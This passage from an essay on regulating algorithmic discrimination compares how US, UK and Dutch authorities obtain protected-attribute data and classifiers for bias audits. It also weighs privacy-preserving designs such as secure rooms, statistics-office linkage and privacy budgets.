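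The city doesn't routinely receive the records or query the tool. This protects applicants' privacy well, since the summary contains only totals and auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. But an official who reads a figure such as 0.83 in the summary can't tell whether the auditor calculated it correctly or chose suitable data.

Officials also struggle to find out which employers should have published an audit. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

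An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found weaknesses in the city's checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about, and a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI.

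The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better handling of complaints should help, but the city still couldn't check the published ratios without counts for each group and some way to compare them with the employer's records.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess those systems every year, but the state replaced it before it took effect. As ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains, the new law, SB 26-189, drops both duties and focuses on notifying people about automated decisions. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced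 by Narrower Statute* noted in May 2026 that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Under Colorado's amended AI law, companies will have to keep records for at least three years of how they used automated tools in decisions, the National Law Review reports. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Because violations count as deceptive trade practices, the attorney general can probably use the state's consumer protection powers to demand the records. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such tools. EPIC also objects that individuals can't sue.

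California has two relevant sets of rules. The first, in force since October 2025, applies existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems and requires employers to keep data from them for four years. Employers don't have to test for bias, but whether they did can count for or against them in a discrimination case. The state's civil rights agency would normally see the data only when it investigates.

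The second set of rules comes from California's privacy regulator and covers automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Companies already using such systems have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on notices and opting out. They must also assess the risks of their systems and, from April 2028, send the regulator basic information about these assessments. The regulator can demand the full reports, but a report may discuss discrimination without including anything an official could use to measure it. The rules will also exclude much of consumer lending, because California's privacy law exempts financial data that a federal privacy law already covers.

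### What Britain's two main regulators can demand

British law still forbids indirect discrimination by employers and service providers, including lenders, unless they can justify it. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI. Two of them cover most of the economy. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law in Great Britain, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law throughout the UK.

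The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can order a company to provide information, and it can inspect the company's premises and watch how it handles personal data. It can do this to check compliance, without first suspecting discrimination. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds two powers, which the ICO's William Malcolm described in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), a transcript of evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. He said the ICO would be able to compel witnesses and to require a technical report from an outside expert at the company's expense. The expert could study how the company built and tested a model, so ICO staff might not need to copy the training data themselves.

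The ICO examines bias by asking whether a company uses personal data fairly. Malcolm told the committee that collecting as little data as possible can sometimes increase bias, which creates a tension in the ICO's role.

The EHRC has the stronger legal basis for pursuing discrimination because it enforces the Equality Act. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that the EHRC can examine the data behind a system if it finds potentially discriminatory outcomes. To investigate a particular company, it must first suspect an unlawful act, which is difficult when nobody has compared outcomes by group. It can avoid this problem by opening a general inquiry into a subject or industry, which also lets it demand information.

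The EHRC's budget limits it more than its powers do. Parliament's committee heard that the EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson described as a 35% cut over ten years. It can therefore pursue few cases. It supported the case of an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log in to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. Stephenson noted that the driver couldn't have afforded to go to court alone.

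She also pointed to areas that no specialised regulator closely monitors, such as social security. The tax authority used travel data to look for people who had kept claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of cases the person had not left for good. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned by land from the Republic of Ireland. An audit that compared error rates by region might have caught these errors early, without any data on ethnicity.

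### Can a British company record ethnicity to check for bias?

A condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 lets British companies use sensitive data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality. The use must be necessary to find out whether groups receive equal treatment, and its aim must be to promote or maintain equal treatment. As in the EU, companies need no such condition to compare men with women.

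Under this condition, a company can't use the data to make decisions about a particular person or in a way likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. A person can also tell the company in writing to stop using their data for this purpose. The company needs a written policy on how it complies and how long it keeps the data.

The British condition is simpler than the new exception in the EU's AI Act. The use of the data must still be necessary, but a company doesn't have to show that synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. The condition also doesn't specifically ban letting other parties see the data, which makes it easier to bring in an outside auditor. The privacy protections are therefore looser, but a company that shares the records must still comply with ordinary data protection law.

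But British lenders don't have to collect these data, because the UK has no equivalent of HMDA. Public bodies have more reason to collect them than private lenders do, because they have a duty to consider how their policies affect equality.

### What the Joint Committee recommended

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in September 2026. The report argues that British law puts too much responsibility on the organisations that use AI systems and too little on those that build them. A lender that buys a credit model may be liable if the model discriminates, even if the lender cannot see how the seller trained it.

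According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), regulators also lack the power to test systems before release or to block dangerous ones. The ICO and EHRC confirmed in February that neither could veto a product, although companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data. The committee wants a dedicated AI law that would:

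- require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights
- make developers as well as users check for and prevent unacceptable risks
- require organisations to disclose when and how they use AI in decisions with significant effects
- create a single independent regulator with power to set codes of practice and punish violations

The committee would ban some uses outright. It regards the EU's AI Act as a useful starting point for developers' duties (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*), but doesn't want heavy obligations for low-risk systems.

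Prior approval could give a regulator access to a classifier before it harms anyone. For example, the regulator could run the classifier on its own audit dataset and ask for training data only if it found a gap between groups. But the committee's summary doesn't propose that anyone collect applicants' ethnicity. Without that data, the regulator could check a credit model for suspicious inputs but would struggle to measure the model's effect on the lender's real applicants.

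In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified a similar lack of access. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the absence of statutory powers to inspect models among the gaps in British law, but mainly concerns the most advanced AI systems. The government had two months to answer the Joint Committee, and in December 2026 the UK still had no dedicated AI law.

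### Who gets the protected attribute, and who gets the classifier?

The table compares what each arrangement gives a regulator. "On request" means that officials have to ask for it in an examination or investigation.

| Arrangement | Protected attribute | Classifier or details of how it works | Individual decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDA, mortgages | Race and sex, routinely | Only the results of underwriting software | Routinely |
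| Federal examinations, other consumer loans | Usually estimated race and sex | On request | On request |
| New York City, hiring | No, only published ratios | No | No |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | No duty to collect it | Some records on request | Some records on request |
| California's privacy rules | No duty to collect it | Risk assessments on request | Not routinely |
| UK regulators | On request, if the company has it | On request | On request |

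With HMDA data, an American mortgage regulator can see a gap between groups but has to send examiners to find out whether the model caused it. British regulators can study the model but may be unable to measure such a gap. Of the three systems, Local Law 144 exposes the fewest people's data to officials, but it also gives them the least evidence.

The protected attribute is harder to obtain later than the classifier. If a company has kept its classifier, a regulator can still test it a year after the decisions. The regulator can't easily go back to 10,000 former applicants and ask their ethnicity, and those who reply may not be typical. Under HMDA, US lenders avoid this problem by collecting the answers when people apply, but this also leaves the government with a permanent file on millions of mortgage applicants. A British lender that has never asked about ethnicity creates no such file,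 but it also has no ethnicity data to give a regulator that demands it.

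## Who should hold the data, and under what rules?

In most audits the regulator shouldn't hold the full records. It's safer for the company to keep the decisions, for a separate body to hold the protected attribute, and for the regulator to get summary tables first and individual records only if the tables show a problem. This takes longer and gives the regulator less detail, but public bodies have leaked and misused personal data often enough to justify it.

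### What has gone wrong in public custody

In March 2023 the CFPB told Congress that an employee had sent consumers' data to a personal email account. CNN's *CFPB says employee sent confidential data of 256,000 consumers to personal email* reported that two spreadsheets listed names and account numbers for about 256,000 accounts at one institution. The institution used the numbers internally, and nobody could use them to get into an account. According to The Hill's *CFPB staffer forwarded data on 250K consumers to personal account*, the employee was authorised to see the data for daily work, so limiting access to authorised staff would not have prevented the leak. The CFPB fired the employee and found no sign that the data had gone any further, Banking Dive reports. But when SC Media's *Nearly 256K impacted by CFPB data breach* appeared, the former employee had not yet complied with a request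 to delete the emails and prove it.

An intruder gained access to the email system of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. Microsoft alerted the agency in February 2025 to odd activity by an account with administrator privileges. The WBK Firm's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the breach affected more than 100 mailboxes and roughly 150,000 emails, going back to May 2024. The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances, and the head of the agency blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" in the OCC's announcement (2025). Two months after the discovery, the OCC (2025) wrote to banks that it still didn't know whether the intruder had obtained their customers' data. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly responded by sending the agency much less information electronically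 (BeyondMachines, *U.S. Treasury's Comptroller reports email breach exposed sensitive financial institution data*, 2025), which would have made supervision harder.

The Dutch tax authority harmed people by using data it held. It should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014, but it still had them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Inspectors used these records in deciding which families to investigate for benefit fraud, and the authority was fined for discrimination, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). It received a separate fine of €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The authority had no legal basis for the list, and people put on it by mistake often faced serious consequences,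 according to EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*.

The tax authority hadn't collected nationality to test for discrimination. But Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) argue in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that even data collected for that purpose could later be used to target the people it describes. Government agencies increasingly ask companies for data, and details such as country of birth or language can help officials identify people without immigration papers. A lender's record of its applicants' ethnicity could help in the same way.

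Their example of data put to a new use is PATTERN, a program that the US government developed in 2019 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to decide who could leave prison for home confinement during the pandemic. The example shows how readily governments find new uses for data, but PATTERN wasn't a fairness dataset, so it isn't evidence that they have done this with data from discrimination audits. Fear of misuse can also make people withhold information. Andrus and Villeneuve cite the dating app Grindr, where far fewer users disclosed their HIV status after it emerged that the company had shared this information with analytics firms. If minority applicants stop stating their ethnicity for similar reasons, an audit becomes least reliable for the people it should protect.

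### Five arrangements

The table compares who can see individual people's data under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can read individual decisions | Who can connect them with the protected attribute | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator takes copies | Company and regulator | Regulator | American mortgage data |
| Regulator works in a secure room | Company, and officials while they are in the room | Officials in the room, if someone supplies the attribute | Dutch childcare inquiry |
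| Third party holds the attribute | Company, and the third party if it does the matching | Third party | Proposed in Britain |
| Statistics office links the data | Company and statistics office | Statistics office | Dutch student grants audit |
| Company tests itself | Company | Company | Meta's housing advertisements |

A regulator with its own copy of the data can regroup applicants, repeat the analysis years later and build alternative models, and the company can't alter the evidence afterwards. But thieves could steal this second complete file, or officials could misuse it. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, a proposal by Cohen, Dvoskin and other legal scholars for stronger American agencies, describes the most extensive version, called full reproducibility. The agency would get a snapshot of all the data, code and software it needs to retrain the model. The proposal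 reserves this for systems that could endanger the public and for companies that have already cheated a regulator, partly because storing and documenting so much is expensive.

**Secure rooms.** Officials can instead examine the data on the company's premises, or through a locked-down computer system that lets them run calculations without downloading records. Cohen and colleagues want every agency to have the power of on-site inspection. Secure rooms would stop officials from emailing records home or keeping them in the regulator's mailboxes. But officials can still read individual files, and someone has to check that the tables they take away don't identify anyone. If the company runs the room, it can also watch what officials look at and prepare its defence, and officials need some way to confirm that its files are complete, such as comparing them with applicants' own decision letters.

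Veale and Binns's *Fairer Machine Learning in the Real World* (2017) proposed that a trusted third party store only the data needed to discover discrimination and make models fairer. This arrangement suits organisations that don't hold protected attributes themselves. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation explored the idea as "data intermediaries" in *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer*. techUK's *The future of ethical data sharing* describes an intermediary that would collect and manage demographic data for organisations. An applicant could tell the intermediary her ethnicity once, and each lender she applied to could send its decision and a coded identifier for her.

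In *Demographic Data Survey Full Report*, a survey by the polling firm Deltapoll for CDEI, most respondents said they would be comfortable sharing demographic data with a third party that checks fairness. They were least positive about a large technology company holding identifiable data on their sexuality, with a group of ordinary citizens deciding how to use it. A citizens' panel may therefore do little to reassure people who distrust the holder.

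An intermediary that served 20 lenders would know the ethnicity of all their applicants, which would make it a more attractive target for attackers than any one lender. Someone would also have to pay for it, and lenders that did could put pressure on it. It would have to refuse some of the lenders' questions, because a developer can learn an applicant's ethnicity by comparing the parity gaps of two nearly identical models.

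If the company runs the tests, nobody needs to make another copy of the records, and the company may not even need to see individual answers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, describes how Apple checks whether setting up a digital identity card works equally well for different groups. Users can choose to share their details, and differential privacy keeps both Apple and the state that issues the card from learning any individual's answers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, recommends safeguards including pseudonyms, encryption and access controls tied to a purpose, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

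The weakness is that the company chooses and supplies the data. Meta's outside reviewer could confirm Meta's arithmetic but had no data on individual users to check the totals against. Cohen and colleagues propose letting agencies order a company to run particular experiments and creating a federal board to oversee the auditors. These measures would help, but an agency would still need to look at some real records to know that the company ran the tests honestly.

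### How a statistics office audited the Dutch student grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, looked for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while living with their parents. It chose whom to check partly by a simple formula that gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or registered near their parents. The formula didn't use ethnicity or nationality, but Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that it contributed to indirect discrimination that went unnoticed for over ten years.

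After journalists reported possible discrimination by DUO in 2023, investigators had no reliable data on students' origins. They relied on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The consultancy PwC compared migration statistics by postcode but could not say with certainty whether DUO had treated similar students alike. DUO then turned to Statistics Netherlands, which has records of where residents and their parents were born.

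1. DUO sent the office student records with citizen service numbers, as Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB* explains. Other details included each student's risk category and the result of any check.
2. The office matched the records with its data on origins.
3. It returned only counts for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld the smallest groups.
4. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation, used the counts to compare students at each stage of the process.

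Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports results for 2014, when about 249,000 students received the grant. The formula was 2.0 times as likely to classify students with a non-European background as high risk as students of Dutch origin. DUO was 6.2 times as likely to select them by hand for a home visit, and they were 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

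The counts also showed that the formula caused only part of the problem. Among students the formula had classified as high risk, DUO was still 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background for a check. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of personal prejudice among officials, and suggests that their instructions, such as one to skip student houses, may have been responsible. An auditor who could only query the formula would have missed the larger disparity.

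All this came from tables that didn't reveal any individual student's place of birth to DUO or Algorithm Audit. But using tables meant that Algorithm Audit had to specify its 1,401 groups in advance and couldn't trace individuals to see how the causes combined. The audit also couldn't detect discrimination against grandchildren of migrants, who counted as Dutch because the office doesn't track them separately.

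Tables like these can still reveal information about individual students. DUO knows each student's education, age and distance from home. If 90% of the students with one combination of these had a non-European background, DUO could guess that any of them did and be right nine times out of ten. Rounding also doesn't fully prevent differencing, which means comparing the same table with and without one student. A count of 85 would become 90 and a count of 84 would become 80, so anyone who obtained both tables could sometimes learn that student's origin. A statistics office should therefore refuse requests for nearly identical groups, or add random noise under a privacy budget.

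The method also depends on the state already having the information. It works for birthplace in the Netherlands, but would be harder in a country without a population register, or for religion or sexual orientation. It's also slow. The tables arrived on 6 May 2024, nearly a year after the first press reports and two months after the minister apologised.

### Access that widens in stages

Whoever holds the data, the regulator can start with the least revealing evidence and ask for more only if it finds a reason to. Cohen and colleagues describe three levels: test queries, then disclosure of data and internal documents, then full reproducibility. For discrimination audits, a table of outcomes by group is a better starting point than test queries because it shows what happened to real applicants.

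Suppose a regulator supervises 100 lenders, each with 9,000 majority and 1,000 minority applicants. Ten of the lenders have a true parity gap of 10 points and the rest have none. If the regulator opens the files only where the measured gap exceeds 5 points, it will almost certainly catch all ten, and only about one audit in ten will wrongly flag any of the other 90. Officials would read about 100,000 people's files instead of a million, which spares most applicants the risks of re-identification and theft.

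A lender that knows the threshold can aim for a gap just below it, such as 4.9 points, and some classifiers discriminate without any parity gap. The regulator should therefore also inspect a few of the 90 lenders that passed, chosen at random. Inspecting five would add 50,000 files, and no lender could be sure of avoiding inspection.

### Limits on queries and published results

A regulator should base its auditor's query limit on how many queries the audit needs. Measuring the lender's parity gap to within about 6 points takes 500 people from each group, so the regulator could allow 1,000 queries and ask for a written reason before permitting more. If the classifier returns only decisions, that limit would also give the auditor little opportunity for membership inference.

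Someone other than the auditor should keep the log and check it for suspicious patterns, such as the same application submitted repeatedly with tiny changes. The log should contain codes instead of applicants' details so that it doesn't become another target for theft. For downloads, an automatic block is better than a log, since a log would have recorded the CFPB employee's emails only after they were sent.

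Published results also need a privacy budget, which everyone who uses the dataset has to share. If a regulator, a researcher and the lender's developers each use an ε of 1 on the same applicants, the total is 3. Someone who suspected with 10% confidence that an applicant belonged to the minority could become as much as 69% confident after seeing all the answers, compared with at most 23% after seeing only one user's. One office therefore has to track the total, and it should save part of the budget for a retest after the company corrects its classifier.

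A privacy budget doesn't protect anyone from an official who can read the original records. For that, the regulator needs rules about people.

### Purpose limits, deletion and penalties

Cohen and colleagues want safeguards that keep information collected through monitoring out of unrelated criminal, immigration and national security investigations. These safeguards most directly address the danger that Andrus and Villeneuve describe. Andrus and Villeneuve also want organisations to tell people later how their data helped to find discrimination, and to ask whether they still agree to its use.

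Agencies are poor judges of whether they respect such limits. After the childcare scandal, Dutch ministries and agencies had to check whether they were using birthplace or nationality without good reason. Erasmus Magazine's *DUO must re-examine the processing of personal data* reports that the education minister thought DUO's review wasn't thorough enough. A later government can also repeal a purpose limit, and applicants can't take back the ethnicity data they gave under the old rules.

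Deletion protects against both problems, but the tax authority was more than four years late in deleting its data, which suggests that an outside body should confirm each deletion. Deleting too soon, however, destroys evidence that a lawsuit may need years later. A reasonable compromise is to delete the link between names and protected attributes soon after the audit and keep the tables. The company would keep records of its own decisions for as long as someone could sue.

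Penalties have to cover both companies and the public bodies that hold their data. For companies that obstruct monitoring, Cohen and colleagues propose fines, forced reorganisation and sanctions on individual executives. These penalties would also deter companies from giving auditors false data. Fining a public body is less effective, because the taxpayer pays. Dismissing or prosecuting the official responsible probably deters careless copying better, though neither gets the data back.

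### Will disputes force out the raw data?

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) argue in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* that companies and public bodies should not use privacy as an excuse to refuse auditors the data they need. They point out that algorithm auditors have no equivalent of the legal right to information that financial auditors have. They propose publishing totals as a minimum and also giving auditors secure access to complete individual records, because totals alone can't explain a disparity.

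Grant and Wischik (2020), in *Show Us the Data*, doubt that such a compromise will hold. They argue from the GDPR right to an explanation of an automated decision. A learned classifier's decisions depend on its training data, so the source code doesn't explain them. A rejected applicant who trusts the lender may accept a general explanation, but one who is suing will demand proof that it's true. Proving it means examining the training data in detail, and her lawyers won't settle for an anonymised or partial version. That data describes other borrowers, who have privacy rights of their own. Grant and Wischik conclude that the law can't deliver both privacy and explanation. They are sceptical of data rooms and of letting a judge inspect the data in private, noting that such solutions "remain to be tested".

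The argument is stronger for individual explanations than for group comparisons. When group counts shift the burden of proof to the organisation, as they did for Dutch parents, the claimant doesn't have to explain the classifier, and the organisation itself may want to bring the training data into court.

Two Dutch investigations have also tested restricted access since 2020. In the childcare inquiry, officials examined complete records on the tax authority's premises, and in the student grants audit, Statistics Netherlands analysed the linked records in a secure environment. Both produced findings that embarrassed the government without releasing anyone's file. But a public agency supplied the data in each case, and neither shows whether a hostile litigant would accept results from records she couldn't inspect herself. A court could appoint an independent expert to examine the records for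 her in a secure setting, which seems a better first step than giving thousands of borrowers' records to both sides' lawyers.

### Should anyone collect protected attributes at all?

Nobody can steal or misuse data that doesn't exist, and the nationality scandal is a powerful argument for collecting less. *Imperfect Inferences* (2022) summarises another concern, that demographic data may encourage small adjustments to algorithms where more radical change is needed. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a Dutch state commission on discrimination wants public services to stop using data-driven profiling altogether.

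The best counterexample is DUO, which followed the critics' advice not to register students' ethnicity or origin and still discriminated. Without that data, the discrimination was hard to see, as the minister complained in Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). Ending the profiling alone wouldn't have ended the discrimination, because manual selection added so much to the disparity.

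Holstege and colleagues tried to find the victims of discrimination without knowing anyone's origin. They used a program that repeatedly splits a population to isolate groups with unusual results. Among 214,599 students, it found three clusters. The formula had classified 50% of one cluster as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% of the other two. Students in the first cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents.

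This was a useful warning, but the program sorted students by the same three characteristics as the formula, so it was likely to reproduce the formula. Only the statistics office's tables made it possible to estimate that 41% of the cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% of the others. Without those tables, DUO could have replied that it was checking vocational students who lived near their parents.

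Together, the two Dutch scandals support keeping protected attributes away from whoever makes the decisions and letting a separate body use them to check the results. The tax authority had nationality on file while it was choosing whom to investigate. DUO's officials didn't have students' origins, and for a decade nobody else compared those origins with DUO's decisions.

### The lender under two arrangements

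Suppose the lender with 10,000 applicants operates in a country whose population register records origin, and the law permits two arrangements. In the first, the regulator copies every application and looks up each applicant's origin. In the second, the lender sends the applications to the statistics office, which returns counts by origin, decision and five income ranges, rounded to the nearest ten.

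| | Regulator copies the files | Statistics office returns tables |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator holds | 10,000 people's finances, decisions and origins | 20 counts |
| Measured parity gap | 10 points | 10 points, with a rounding error of at most about 0.6 if it also gets the overall counts |
| Comparing similar applicants | By any characteristic in the files | By income range only |
| What a thief could take from the regulator | Every applicant's file | The counts |
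| Who else holds the linked data | Nobody | The statistics office, until it deletes them |

Both arrangements reveal the gap, and the tables also show whether it persists among people with similar incomes. With about 200 minority applicants in each income range, rounding could shift the gap within a range by up to about 3 points. The tables can't be broken down much more finely. If the regulator asked for 180 combinations of characteristics, as many as the largest set in the student grants audit, each would contain fewer than six minority applicants on average, and the office would withhold the figures for most combinations.

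To find the cause, the regulator could then send two officials to a secure room at the lender. They might read 200 files without names, half from minority applicants whom the lender narrowly refused and half from majority applicants whom it narrowly accepted. That is 2% of the files they would have copied under the other arrangement. If they then looked for a fairer model, they could examine past borrowers' records in the same room.

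The main drawback is delay. If the tables took five months, as each set of data did in the childcare inquiry, about 400 more minority applicants would apply in the meantime, and the lender would refuse about 40 more of them than it would at the majority's approval rate. A regulator could avoid much of this delay by having the statistics office link lenders' data every year instead of waiting for complaints. But the office would then handle every applicant's file each year, including files from lenders that had done nothing wrong.
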